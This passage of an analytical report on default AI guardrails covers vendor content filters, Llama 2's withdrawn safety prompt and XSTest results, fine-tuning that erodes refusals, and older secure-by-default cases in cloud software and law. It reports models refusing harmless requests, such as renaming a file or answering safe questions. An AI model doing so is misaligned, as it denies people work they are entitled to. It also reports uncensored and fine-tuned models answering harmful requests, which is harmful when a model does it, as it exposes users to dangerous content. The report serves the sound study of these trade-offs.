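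The classifier may not have made a mistake in the Sri Lankan case. Microsoft defines medium-severity violence to include historical references to genocide and references to known mass shootings, even when the text doesn't endorse them. If the classifier follows this definition, the default will interfere with ordinary history lessons. Any customer can fix that by blocking only high-severity violence. That fix is unlikely to help a law firm that needs to summarise a bomb threat, because the threat itself would probably count as high severity, and the firm would need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

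A stricter threshold isn't always safer. Microsoft's low-severity category for self-harm includes messages from people describing their own experiences and seeking professional help. The default lets these messages through. If a deployer chooses the strictest setting out of caution, its chatbot could return an error to someone asking for help.

AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists other people whose legitimate work can trigger a refusal: police analysts reading threats, healthcare providers processing crisis care notes, and moderators reviewing user reports. AWS acknowledges that the safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate business need. Some of these refusals come from the model's training, so changing a filter setting wouldn't prevent them.

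Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that harmless cybersecurity, life-science and machine-learning work can trigger its classifiers. Its pricing is a clue to where this happens most. When a classifier stops a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges for it only in categories where it has measured few false positives, which include biological harm but not cyber harm or general harms. Developers can also have a refused request sent automatically to another Claude model, though for some categories the refusal stands.

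### Whether the model's training is enough

The better a model is at refusing harmful requests, the fewer harmful answers a filter has left to stop, while the filter's false positives stay the same. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 ask for something harmful. The model refuses 90 of those, and the filter stops eight of the ten harmful answers that remain. The filter also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or about 50. If a better model refuses 99 of the 100, the filter can stop at most one harmful answer, but it still blocks about 50 harmless messages.

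This is the strongest argument for Google's default, but it gives every mistake equal weight. One answer that encourages a suicide matters far more than 50 error messages. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests arrive more or less at random. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the model's training can reuse it and share it, which makes a second classifier with different weaknesses more valuable than the average suggests.

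A deployer's own instructions can also push a model towards answers it wouldn't otherwise give. In one of Google Cloud's code samples, the developer tells Gemini to "be as mean as possible" and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample output, the filters are at their strictest and block the answer as harassment. The old "Block some" threshold would also have blocked it, because the filter gave it a medium rating, but it would go through with the filters off. The example supports both sides, since the filter caught an answer that the model's training had allowed, but the answer was aimed at the universe, so nobody needed protecting from it.

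To find out which default does less harm, researchers would have to run the same harmful and harmless prompts through one model with the filters on and off, then count the harmful answers and the wrongly blocked requests. Neither Google nor Microsoft reports such a test in its guides to these settings. Outsiders could run one on Gemini fairly easily, because developers can change the thresholds with each request. On Azure, they would need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off.

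None of the five vendors says in its guide how many customers change their filter settings, although the vendors could presumably count them. Google is in the best position to measure the effect of the default because its filter was on by default until September 2024 and is off by default for the newer models. Comparing the share of applications that ran with a filter before and after the change would be the closest equivalent in AI safety to Madrian and Shea's study of pensions.

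## Safety prompts and filters shipped with open-weight models

Google could change the default for Gemini's filters because Gemini runs on Google's servers. A company that publishes an *open-weight model* can't do this, because anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model on their own hardware. Safety training changes the weights, so its effects come with the download. A safety prompt or content filter is separate text or software, which the deployer can leave out. The vendor can't require deployers to get permission first, as Microsoft does on Azure, and it can't turn the control back on later.

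People can remove safety training too. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a profile of 8,608 "uncensored" models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. But many deployers don't want to remove anything, and their safety controls depend on what the vendor's sample code includes.

### System prompts and chat templates

A *system prompt* is the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A *chat template* combines the system prompt and the messages into one text, with markers that show who wrote each part. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that different models are trained with different markers, and that a model performs much worse with the wrong ones. Developers therefore have good reason to copy the vendor's template exactly, and if it includes a default system prompt, they get that too.

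### Llama 2's safety prompt

Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023 with sample code that added a long safety prompt by default. The prompt told the model to "always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe", to avoid harmful or unethical content, and to keep its answers "socially unbiased and positive". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, offered the code to help developers deploy them safely but told developers to do their own safety testing.

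Users soon complained that Llama 2 refused harmless requests. In *‘Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness’*, Zhong describes one user who asked for help renaming a video file, which the model reportedly called "harmful and unethical", and another who wanted a love song. Zhong doesn't report whether either user was running the safety prompt, so the refusals may have come from the model's training.

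In August 2023, less than a month after releasing *Llama 2*, Meta stopped using the prompt as the default and kept it only as an example. In the model's code repository, Meta attributed the change to false refusals, which can result from "overly broad instructions to be cautious". It mentioned an evaluation but gave no figures.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) believe that Meta acted partly in response to an early version of their study, *XSTest*. They measured the difference a safety prompt makes by testing the largest Llama 2 chat model and a smaller model from the French company Mistral, each with and without one. They wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison, and read every answer themselves.

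| Model | Safety prompt | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Yes | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | No | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |

For Llama 2, the prompt mostly added needless refusals, because the model's training already made it refuse the unsafe questions. Mistral's model had much weaker safety training, so it was far less safe than Llama 2 without a prompt, and adding one prevented most of the harmful answers. When Röttger and colleagues told Mistral about the unsafe answers, the company said the model was intentionally unmoderated and created the version with a prompt as an alternative.

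The researchers chose questions likely to confuse a model, so the 38% doesn't measure the refusal rate in ordinary use. Their unsafe questions were also short and direct, so the test could have missed some of the prompt's benefit. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used 400 harmful requests from categories in which models tend to fail. The smallest Llama 2 chat model gave very harmful answers to 2.75% of them without the prompt and to none with it. But the prompt cut the model's score on school maths problems from 20.3% to 6.5%. Removing the prompt probably made Llama 2 slightly less safe and considerably more useful.

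### Copies of the withdrawn prompt

Meta's change didn't reach the copies that other people had made. A copied file from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run models, has the safety prompt written into the code. Hugging Face's guide to chat templates included a line in its Llama 2 example that turned the default prompt off. Hugging Face had to turn the prompt off by default itself in later versions of the library.

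Some copies of the prompt lasted much longer. *Llama 2 13B Chat*, TheBloke's page for a compressed version of one of the models, still had the full prompt in its template and sample code in 2026. People had downloaded the model 561 times in the previous month, but that count doesn't show how many deployers used the prompt. The quick-start instructions at the top of the page leave it out, so a deployer's safety controls could depend on which instructions they followed.

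Others copied less of the prompt. PyTorch's *Llama2ChatTemplate* cites Meta's repository as the source of its format, but its example includes only the prompt's opening sentence, an instruction to be a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant". It omits the detailed safety instructions.

In this case, old copies kept a stricter control that the vendor had dropped, along with the needless refusals it caused, whereas most of the earlier cases involved old copies with a flaw that the vendor had fixed.

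In a discussion of *Update chat template*, a change by pcuenq, Meta's team later recommended using no system prompt with Llama 3.2 unless the developer was giving the model tools. Meta again offered a customisable prompt for Llama 4, reproduced in *Suggested System Prompt*, but its purpose was to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, also came with a safety control separate from its weights. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, a common way to run the model, had a safety checker on by default. The checker compares finished images with a built-in set of concepts and flags any that match closely enough.

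Stable Diffusion's safety checker screened for sexual content but not for violence or gore, according to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had to reverse-engineer the checker to find out what it blocked, because its makers had documented it poorly and obscured its list of concepts. A developer making picture books for children could easily have assumed that it blocked violence and gore too.

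Two later tests also found that the checker missed much unsafe content. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), which invited people to look for harmful images, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe. *Monet* (2026) tested it on community-made models tailored for harmful uses, where it identified 16.67% of unsafe attempts. Both tests were deliberately hard, so neither gives a miss rate for ordinary use. Developers who wanted something better had little choice at first. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes the checker as the only open-source option made for this kind of image model.

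No one seems to have published a count of how many projects removed the checker. Researchers could get a partial count by searching public code, as others did for OpenClaw's settings.

### Fine-tuning with and without the prompt

Deployers can also *fine-tune* an open-weight model by training it further on their own examples. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can weaken a model's refusals even if the examples are harmless medical, legal or programming text. Lyu and colleagues found that the damage depends heavily on whether the safety prompt is present during training.

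The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model on school maths problems, once with Meta's safety prompt before every problem and once without it. Then they tested both versions on 400 harmful requests, with and without the prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only the 5s as harmful.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved |
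|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.32% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0% | 6.52% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.59% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Developers commonly use the same template in training and deployment because a mismatch can make the model worse at its task. Including the safety prompt at both stages produced the highest rate of harmful answers, and a team that copied Meta's original template into its training script and finished product would have done exactly this. Leaving the prompt out of training and adding it afterwards cut harmful answers to 1.08%, but lowered the maths score by 3.5 percentage points.

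One likely reason is that the training examples contain nothing to refuse. The safety prompt appears thousands of times, always followed by a cooperative answer, so the model may learn to treat it as a signal to cooperate. A prompt left out of training keeps more of its original effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest something similar but call their understanding of the mechanism "quite limited". Switching to a differently worded safety prompt after training didn't fully restore the model's refusals, so the effect probably isn't limited to the exact wording used in training.

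The effect also appeared with other models and tasks, though its size varied. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 27% of the time when the prompt was used throughout, and 4.5% of the time when it was added only after training. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical conversations, the figures were 3.75% and 1.5%.

The researchers also mixed 2,483 examples of refusals into the maths training. This nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, even when the prompt was used both during and after training. It worked less well on 100 harmful requests disguised as maths problems, of which the model answered 12% when the prompt was used in both stages and 4% when it was left out of training. A deployer who can't predict how people will phrase harmful requests should probably add refusal examples and use the prompt only after training.

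Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), does the reverse, training with a safety prompt and testing without one. Latif and colleagues point out that developers of open models can't assume users will add a prompt. Their method reduced unsafe output from a small reasoning model, although the same AI judge scored both the training and the final test. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, because the training had a different purpose. Latif and colleagues rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, and the prompt helped it produce refusals to reward, whereas the maths training rewarded only correct answers.

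### What developers of open models publish now

Developers of open models still leave most of the controls outside the model to the deployer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers may need extra safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's own services. Meta's instructions for Llama 3, like those for Llama 2, mention filters as something developers "can also deploy" and refer them to a separate repository for sample code, so a developer who runs only the basic example gets no filter.

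OpenAI also publishes a companion filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The developer gives it a *policy prompt*, which is a written set of rules, and the content to check. The filter judges whether the content breaks the rules and shows its reasoning. Older filters learn their rules in training, but McKay explains in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that developers can change gpt-oss-safeguard's rules without retraining it.

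In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policy prompts for protecting teenagers. They cover six areas, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports that the release followed a year of lawsuits from the families of young people who had died after long interactions with ChatGPT. The prompts can also work with other companies' models.

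Meta's prompt went to the chatbot itself, so it changed every answer, including answers to maths problems. A policy prompt avoids this because it goes to a separate model. Before letting that model block anything, a deployer can test the prompt on old conversations to see how many harmless messages get flagged.

Deployers have to do more work to use a filter, though. They need to run a second model, which may be larger than the chatbot it checks, and decide what happens when it flags something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the filter when speed matters less than the quality of the judgement, and leaves developers to decide "how, if at all," to use its conclusions. OpenAI also encourages them to adapt the policies to their own uses.

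No public figures seem to show how many deployers use the teen policies or any companion filter, and download counts wouldn't settle it.

Even less information is available about Chinese models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of ten of the most widely adopted open-weight models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. It checked for safety techniques such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but not for recommended prompts or companion filters. Deployers can't rely on model cards, the vendors' own summaries, for this information either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that model cards concentrate on performance and that their risk sections are optional and often underdeveloped.

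A setting that isn't meant to control safety can still affect it. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a "thinking" switch that makes the model reason at length before it answers. Latif and colleagues sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 and found that all four gave more unsafe answers with thinking on. The share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the second-smallest model, but only from 18.3% to 20% in the largest they tested. A deployer who turns thinking on to get better answers may not expect it to weaken refusals.

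## Older software whose defaults were made safe, by choice or by law

Apart from Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's changed default, AI vendors have published very little about what happened after they changed a setting. Older software has a longer record. Amazon, MongoDB, Microsoft and Google each made a well-known default stricter, and someone collected figures around the time of each change, though seldom the most useful ones.

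| | Old default | New default | Date | Who got it | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 storage | Owners could make private storage public directly | Amazon blocks this until the owner removes the block | April 2023 | New storage only | Public share: 1.5% in 2023, 1.48% in 2024 |
| MongoDB database | Accepts connections from every network | Accepts them only from its own machine | 2014 for some installations, 2017 for the rest | New installations, and upgrades without an old configuration file | Open servers: over 40,000 in early 2015, 3,100 in 2026 |
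| Microsoft Office macros from the internet | Off, but users could turn them on with a click | Blocked | 2022 | Existing installations, through updates | Attack campaigns: just under 70 in October 2021, just over 21 in June 2022 |
| Google accounts | Password only | Password and a second step | From 2021 | Existing accounts that Google selected | 50% fewer compromised accounts |

### Amazon S3 and the block on public storage

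Companies use Amazon's S3 service to keep files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets "have always been private by default", though people often describe Amazon's change as making S3 private. Leaks happened when an owner made a bucket public by mistake, or made it public on purpose and forgot what was in it.

In 2018 AWS added a control that rejects any setting that would open a bucket to everyone. It was on by default for buckets created on the AWS website, but not for those created by scripts and other software. In April 2023 AWS turned it on for all new buckets. An owner who wants to make a new bucket public now has to remove the control first, so a single mistake no longer exposes the bucket. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) stated that nothing would change for existing buckets.

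Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined the settings of thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. The share of storage buckets with a block on public access rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share that were effectively public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%.

The comparison can't show that the new default failed. The 73% and the 1.5% come from Datadog's 2023 edition, published seven months after AWS changed the default, so there is no true "before" figure. The change also left older public buckets as they were. Some buckets are public for good reasons, such as holding a website's images, and Datadog doesn't separate these from the mistakes. Even a small percentage of public buckets can affect many companies, though. In the undated *State of AWS Security*, Datadog found that 2% of buckets were public but that 36% of organisations using S3 had at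 least one.

The result was more encouraging at Microsoft, which began blocking public access on cloud storage accounts created after November 2023. Datadog found that the public share of Azure's storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% over roughly the following year. Some of that fall could be dilution, because adding private containers lowers the public share even if nobody makes an old one private. But the number of containers would have had to nearly double for dilution to explain all of it. Datadog calls secure defaults "extremely powerful", which fits its Azure figures much better than its Amazon ones.

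Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reports that the use of such blocks was levelling off by 2025, and notes that Amazon's 2023 default doesn't cover older buckets.

### Reaching the installations that already exist

Another Amazon setting shows how far old installations can lag behind safer defaults. Programs on Amazon's rented servers get their passwords from an internal service, and attackers have tricked programs into handing those passwords over. A second version of the service, IMDSv2, makes this much harder, but for years customers had to require it on each server separately. In late 2022 AWS let server images (the ready-made systems new servers start from) require IMDSv2, and turned this requirement on for one of its own popular images.

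In September 2024, Datadog found that 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks required IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. The default on new images probably accounts for part of the gap. But AWS had also added a setting in March 2024 that let customers require the safer version for all future servers in a region, and awareness of the problem had grown, so some of the newer servers required it because customers chose to.

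Datadog's data suggest that vendors' fear of breaking old installations is often exaggerated. Only 32% of servers required the safer version, but 70% had used nothing else for two weeks. Their owners could have required it without noticing any difference, although a program that runs once a month could still have failed.

AWS has since used this kind of check to apply a new default to existing storage. In April 2026 it turned off a rarely needed form of encryption, in which customers supply their own keys, for all new buckets. According to AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon S3*, it also turned the feature off for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted that way. A hosted AI service could use the same method, since it can see whether a customer uses a risky feature before withdrawing it.

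Some AI services still have unsafe defaults. When Azure creates an AI resource, it also generates long-lived keys, which are non-expiring passwords for programs, without anyone having to approve them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that 97% of organisations using these resources leave that default in place. Nearly half of the organisations that use Gemini have long-lived Gemini keys in use, and only 17% of those on Amazon Bedrock use Bedrock's equivalent. The Azure figure counts available keys, whether or not anyone uses them, so the three figures can't be ranked directly. Even so, 97% is a very high rate for professional engineers to accept a default.

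### MongoDB: more open servers after the change

Early versions of the MongoDB database accepted connections from every network and required no login. A user named Roman Shtylman reported the problem in February 2012. According to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, changing the setting took a little over two years, and a maintenance release of an older version still had the unsafe default in April 2015.

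The change was also incomplete. According to MongoDB's documentation, the official packages for the main families of Linux listened only on the local machine by default from version 2.6. All other installations kept the old default until version 3.6, which MongoDB (2017) announced that November. For more than three years, the same version could be safe or unsafe by default, depending on where the deployer had downloaded it.

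At first, the new default seemed to make little difference. *SoK* (2016), a review of security traps in protocol design, reports more than 40,000 unprotected databases in February 2015. Shodan found nearly 30,000 that July, and its operators hoped the problem would go away as people upgraded. By December it found at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was 3.0.7, released after the default changed.

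Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* suggests that people might be choosing a less secure address themselves, or might be upgrading the software but keeping an old configuration file that overrides the new default. MongoDB's documentation suggests a third explanation. Anyone who installed 3.0.7 from something other than an official Linux package still got the old default, so some of these deployers may have changed nothing. Shodan's counts don't distinguish the three groups, and only the second and third would have needed further action from MongoDB.

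Far fewer MongoDB servers are fully open now than in 2015. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet. Of these, 3,100 were fully open, about a tenth of the 2015 counts.

The default doesn't fully explain this. In early 2017, before MongoDB had finished changing it, attackers hijacked more than 33,000 open databases, wiping the contents and demanding payment, according to SecurityWeek. The attacks gave victims a strong reason to set passwords, and news of them may have given other operators a reason nearly as strong. The scans also used different methods, and Morag's count of "fully exposed" servers may be narrower than the earlier ones. The new default probably prevented many exposures, but no published figure isolates its effect.

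Copied files still undo MongoDB's safer default. In three months, Morag, who works for the security company Flare, found 763 container images on Docker Hub that set MongoDB to listen on every network. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. As with Ollama's container, such an image exposes the database only if the deployer also opens its port to the outside. Nothing else then protects the data, because the safer default changed only the address MongoDB listens on and left the login off. Morag's team put open test databases online, and attackers wiped every one within days. Of the 3,100 open servers, 1,416 already contained a ransom note.

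Software that by default listened only on the local address and required a login would still have one protection if someone carelessly turned off the other. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, recommends both defaults for the frameworks developers use to build those servers.

### Office macros: attackers who moved before the block arrived

A macro is a small program inside a document. Criminals used to email Word and Excel files containing malicious macros and invent a reason for the recipient to click the button that turned them on. Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet. Users could no longer turn them on with one click and had to read more about the risk first.

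Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that use of macro-enabled attachments in attack campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The underlying numbers are small. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros, the main kind, in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

Much of the decline happened while many users could still run macros the old way, so the dates don't fit the explanation that the block itself stopped the attacks. The period Proofpoint measured begins four months before Microsoft announced the VBA change and ends while the change was still rolling out. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft then paused the rollout in early July and resumed it later that month. Proofpoint thinks attackers responded to the announcements, which is plausible because their income depends on such changes.

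Other things changed in the same months. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* reports that Microsoft had also disabled an older type of Excel macro by default by February 2022. A few large criminal groups can also shift the totals. The group that spreads the Emotet malware caused a spike in the older macros in March, reduced its activity in April and began trying other file types.

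Attackers turned to other file types. Campaigns that used container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175% over the same period. Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Office blocks macros in files with that label. When an attacker put a document inside a disk image, only the image got the label, so Office didn't block the document's macros. The recipient still had to turn on the macro, so this only returned users to the old level of protection. Other container files held malicious programs, or shortcuts to them, and didn't use macros.

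Proofpoint doesn't give the totals behind the 175%, so its figures don't show whether attacks fell overall. More than half of the 15 groups it saw using disk images had started doing so after January 2022, so the new default did force many criminals to change how they worked. But the figures don't count victims, so they don't show whether the default made those criminals less successful, which matters more to people who use email.

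### Google's automatic second step

Two-step verification requires something besides a password at login, such as a tap on the user's phone. Google had offered it for years as an opt-in control, but in 2021 began turning it on for people who hadn't asked for it. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* set a target of adding 150 million accounts by the end of the year. Two-step verification would be compulsory for 2 million YouTube creators.

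*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) announced in February 2022 that Google had reached the target and that compromised accounts had fallen by 50% "among those users". Of the four companies' changes, only Google's has a published figure for the harm itself.

It isn't clear what Google compared. Kim's wording suggests the same accounts before and after enrolment, while SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* describes a comparison between enrolled accounts and the rest. Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably configured, as HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) mentions, and people who keep their account settings in order may be less likely to be hacked anyway, so comparing them with the rest could overstate the benefit. A before-and-after comparison would avoid that problem, but a change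 in the number of attacks could affect the result.

Google also didn't disclose how many accounts were compromised, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted, and Kim doesn't report how many people turned the second step off again. Google had a strong incentive to publish a flattering number. It is easy to believe that breaches fell, because a thief with a stolen password now needs something else as well, but there is much less reason to trust the figure of exactly half.

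Unlike Mage AI's new login, Google's change reached existing users, because Google hosts their accounts. Google also reduced the risk of locking people out by starting with accounts that were ready for a second login step, a precaution similar to AWS checking for encrypted files first.

### Britain's ban on universal default passwords

Many cheap cameras, routers and baby monitors used to leave the factory with the same password, which anyone could look up. Since 29 April 2024, it has been illegal in the UK to supply consumer connected products with universal default or easily guessable passwords. A manufacturer can comply by giving each device its own password, provided it isn't just the next number in a series. *Regulations*, guidance from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), also lists requirements to publish a way to report security problems and to state how long the product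 will receive security updates.

The law covers stock that was already in warehouses and shops on that date. Manufacturers told the government they might have to scrap some of it. The law doesn't require anyone to replace devices people already had at home. Australia's similar rules cover only products made on or after 4 March 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*.

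DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology department, gives the maximum penalty as £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. But manufacturers certify their own compliance, and no outside body has to test the product, as InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains.

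The best official evidence of compliance dates from just before the law took effect. In early 2024, 17 of 33 manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that all their products already met the password rule, and 28 thought they were at least quite likely to meet it by the deadline. The researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, so fewer than one in ten took part. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply, so the survey probably overstates compliance. The researchers also examined public information about 70 companies and judged 32 to be at least "somewhat compliant" on passwords.

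Neither figure shows what the ban achieved. Companies that met the rule in early 2024 may have been preparing for it, or they may have stopped using shared passwords years earlier. Repeating the study would help, as would buying a few hundred devices and trying the obvious passwords.

There is little later evidence on compliance. SafeShark, which helps manufacturers comply and so benefits from concern about non-compliance, described the level it had found as "deeply concerning" in Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. OPSS's list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 includes actions over toys, fire doors and foaming soap, but none over a connected product's security. The closest case is a network cable that OPSS banned because of its fire rating. The absence of security cases could mean that manufacturers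 comply, that OPSS settles such cases informally, or that it is making little effort to find violations.

The law is more useful to AI deployers as a model than as protection, because it applies to consumer devices and the software that comes with them. It covers a smart speaker with an AI assistant but not an Ollama server that a company installs for itself. The law bans the kind of default password published in Mage AI's documentation from consumer devices such as doorbells.

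### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends the idea from passwords to settings in general, and from devices to software sold separately. It requires products to be supplied "with a secure by default configuration" that the user can restore, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. That would help deployers who never get round to installing a vendor's fixes.

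The Act became law in December 2024. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. The requirement for secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027, so there can't yet be any evidence of its effect. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so the law, too, won't affect most old installations. A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover.

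Much AI software is open source, and the Act treats it according to who makes money from it. The manufacturer's obligations don't apply to software that its makers give away and don't monetise, or to volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use are "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't have to guarantee secure defaults and can't be fined. A company that builds open-source code into a product it sells is responsible for the finished product.

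These rules leave a gap for reference implementations. If a vendor published free sample code with the login switched off and earned nothing from it, the duty would fall on whoever later sold a product based on that code. A deployer who copied the sample for internal use would have no manufacturer to hold responsible. The rules are less clear about a company that gives away a tool to attract customers for a paid version, since that may count as making money from the tool.

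The Act also mostly excludes hosted services, unless they are part of how a product works, so it is unlikely to affect the default filters on Azure OpenAI or the Gemini API.

### Official guidance that mentions AI

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code is voluntary and sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system, from design to decommissioning. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard makes it easier for customers to demand these practices in contracts, but following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

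The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published secure-by-design guidance in April 2023 and revised it that October to say that the principles also apply to AI software. They suggest replacing the "hardening guide", a list of things customers should do to make a product safe, with a "loosening guide". The product would start with strict settings, and the guide would explain how to relax each one and the risk of doing so. OpenClaw's documentation is a hardening guide in this sense, because it gives owners a "hardened baseline" to paste in.

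CISA's guidance has never been binding, and neither is the pledge it invited software companies to sign in May 2024. In June 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that removed a plan to require the government's software suppliers to submit machine-readable proof that they develop software securely.

None of these laws or documents was written mainly for the guardrails around a model, and they cover them unevenly.

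| | Binding? | Security settings, such as logins | Agent permissions | Filters for hateful or violent content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK password ban | Yes | Passwords only | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, from December 2027 for defaults | Yes | Not mentioned; possibly covered as a security setting | No |
| UK AI code and ETSI standard | No | Yes | Yes, as a principle | No |
| CISA's secure-by-design guidance | No | Yes | Only through general advice on limiting access | No |

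The UK code comes closest to addressing agents. Under it, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job, and should assess the risk of granting them. Letting a coding agent delete a shared repository when its task is to fix a spelling mistake would be hard to reconcile with that. But the code doesn't specify whether the agent should ask a person, use a classifier or run in a sandbox, so Claude Code's old and new defaults could both satisfy it.

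The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can get into a product and to reduce the damage from an incident. A regulator could argue that an agent which reads strangers' messages and runs any command without asking doesn't meet these requirements. The manufacturer could reply that the owner authorised the agent to run commands, which is roughly how OpenClaw defends its default today. It is unclear from the Act's text which argument is right, and no court has had reason to consider the question.

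None of the four covers content filters, because a chatbot insulting a customer is not a security breach. A filter that detects prompt injection is different, since it protects the system from an attacker. Microsoft's opt-in detector for instructions hidden in documents would therefore be a relevant security measure under the UK code, but its default filter for hateful language is not.

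## How to choose a default guardrail

The law leaves most guardrail defaults to vendors, so each vendor must decide whether a control starts on or off for deployers with very different needs. A login requirement protects a company whose chatbot can read personnel files, but it is only a nuisance to a student trying the same software on a laptop. A rough calculation shows which facts about deployers matter most.

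### A simple cost comparison

Suppose some deployers need a control and the rest don't. Those who need it are worse off, on average, without it, and the rest lose a little time or usefulness by running it. Some deployers in each group change the default. The values below are invented and have no units, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Share of deployers who need the control | 0.1 |
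| *H* | Average loss to a deployer who needs it and runs without it | 100 |
| *F* | Cost of the control to a deployer who doesn't need it | 1 |
| *a* | Share of those in need who would turn it on if it were off | 0.2 |
| *b* | Share of those in need who would turn it off if it were on | 0.1 |
| *c* | Share of the others who would turn it off if it were on | 0.3 |

If the control starts off, the cost comes from deployers who need it and don't turn it on. Averaged over all deployers, it is:

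*r*(1 − *a*)*H* = 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8

If the control starts on, some of those in need turn it off and suffer the loss, and some of the others put up with a control they don't need:

*rbH* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)*F* = (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 0.7 × 1) = 1.63

With these numbers, the control should clearly start on. More generally, starting on is cheaper when:

*rH*(1 − *a* − *b*) > (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)*F*

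The term (1 − *a* − *b*) is the effect of the default on the people who need the control. In the example, 90% of them have the control if it starts on and 20% if it starts off, a gap of 70 percentage points. A gap of just over 6 points would justify having the control on by default. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average gap of about 27 points in studies with yes-or-no outcomes, so the control should still start on even if defaults influenced engineers much less than the people in those studies.

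The answer changes if the control drives people to disable it. When *b* rises to 0.75, having the control on by default produces a loss of 8.13, slightly more than having it off. The on default still protects a few more of the deployers who need the control, 25% instead of 20%, but that gain no longer outweighs the loss to everyone else.

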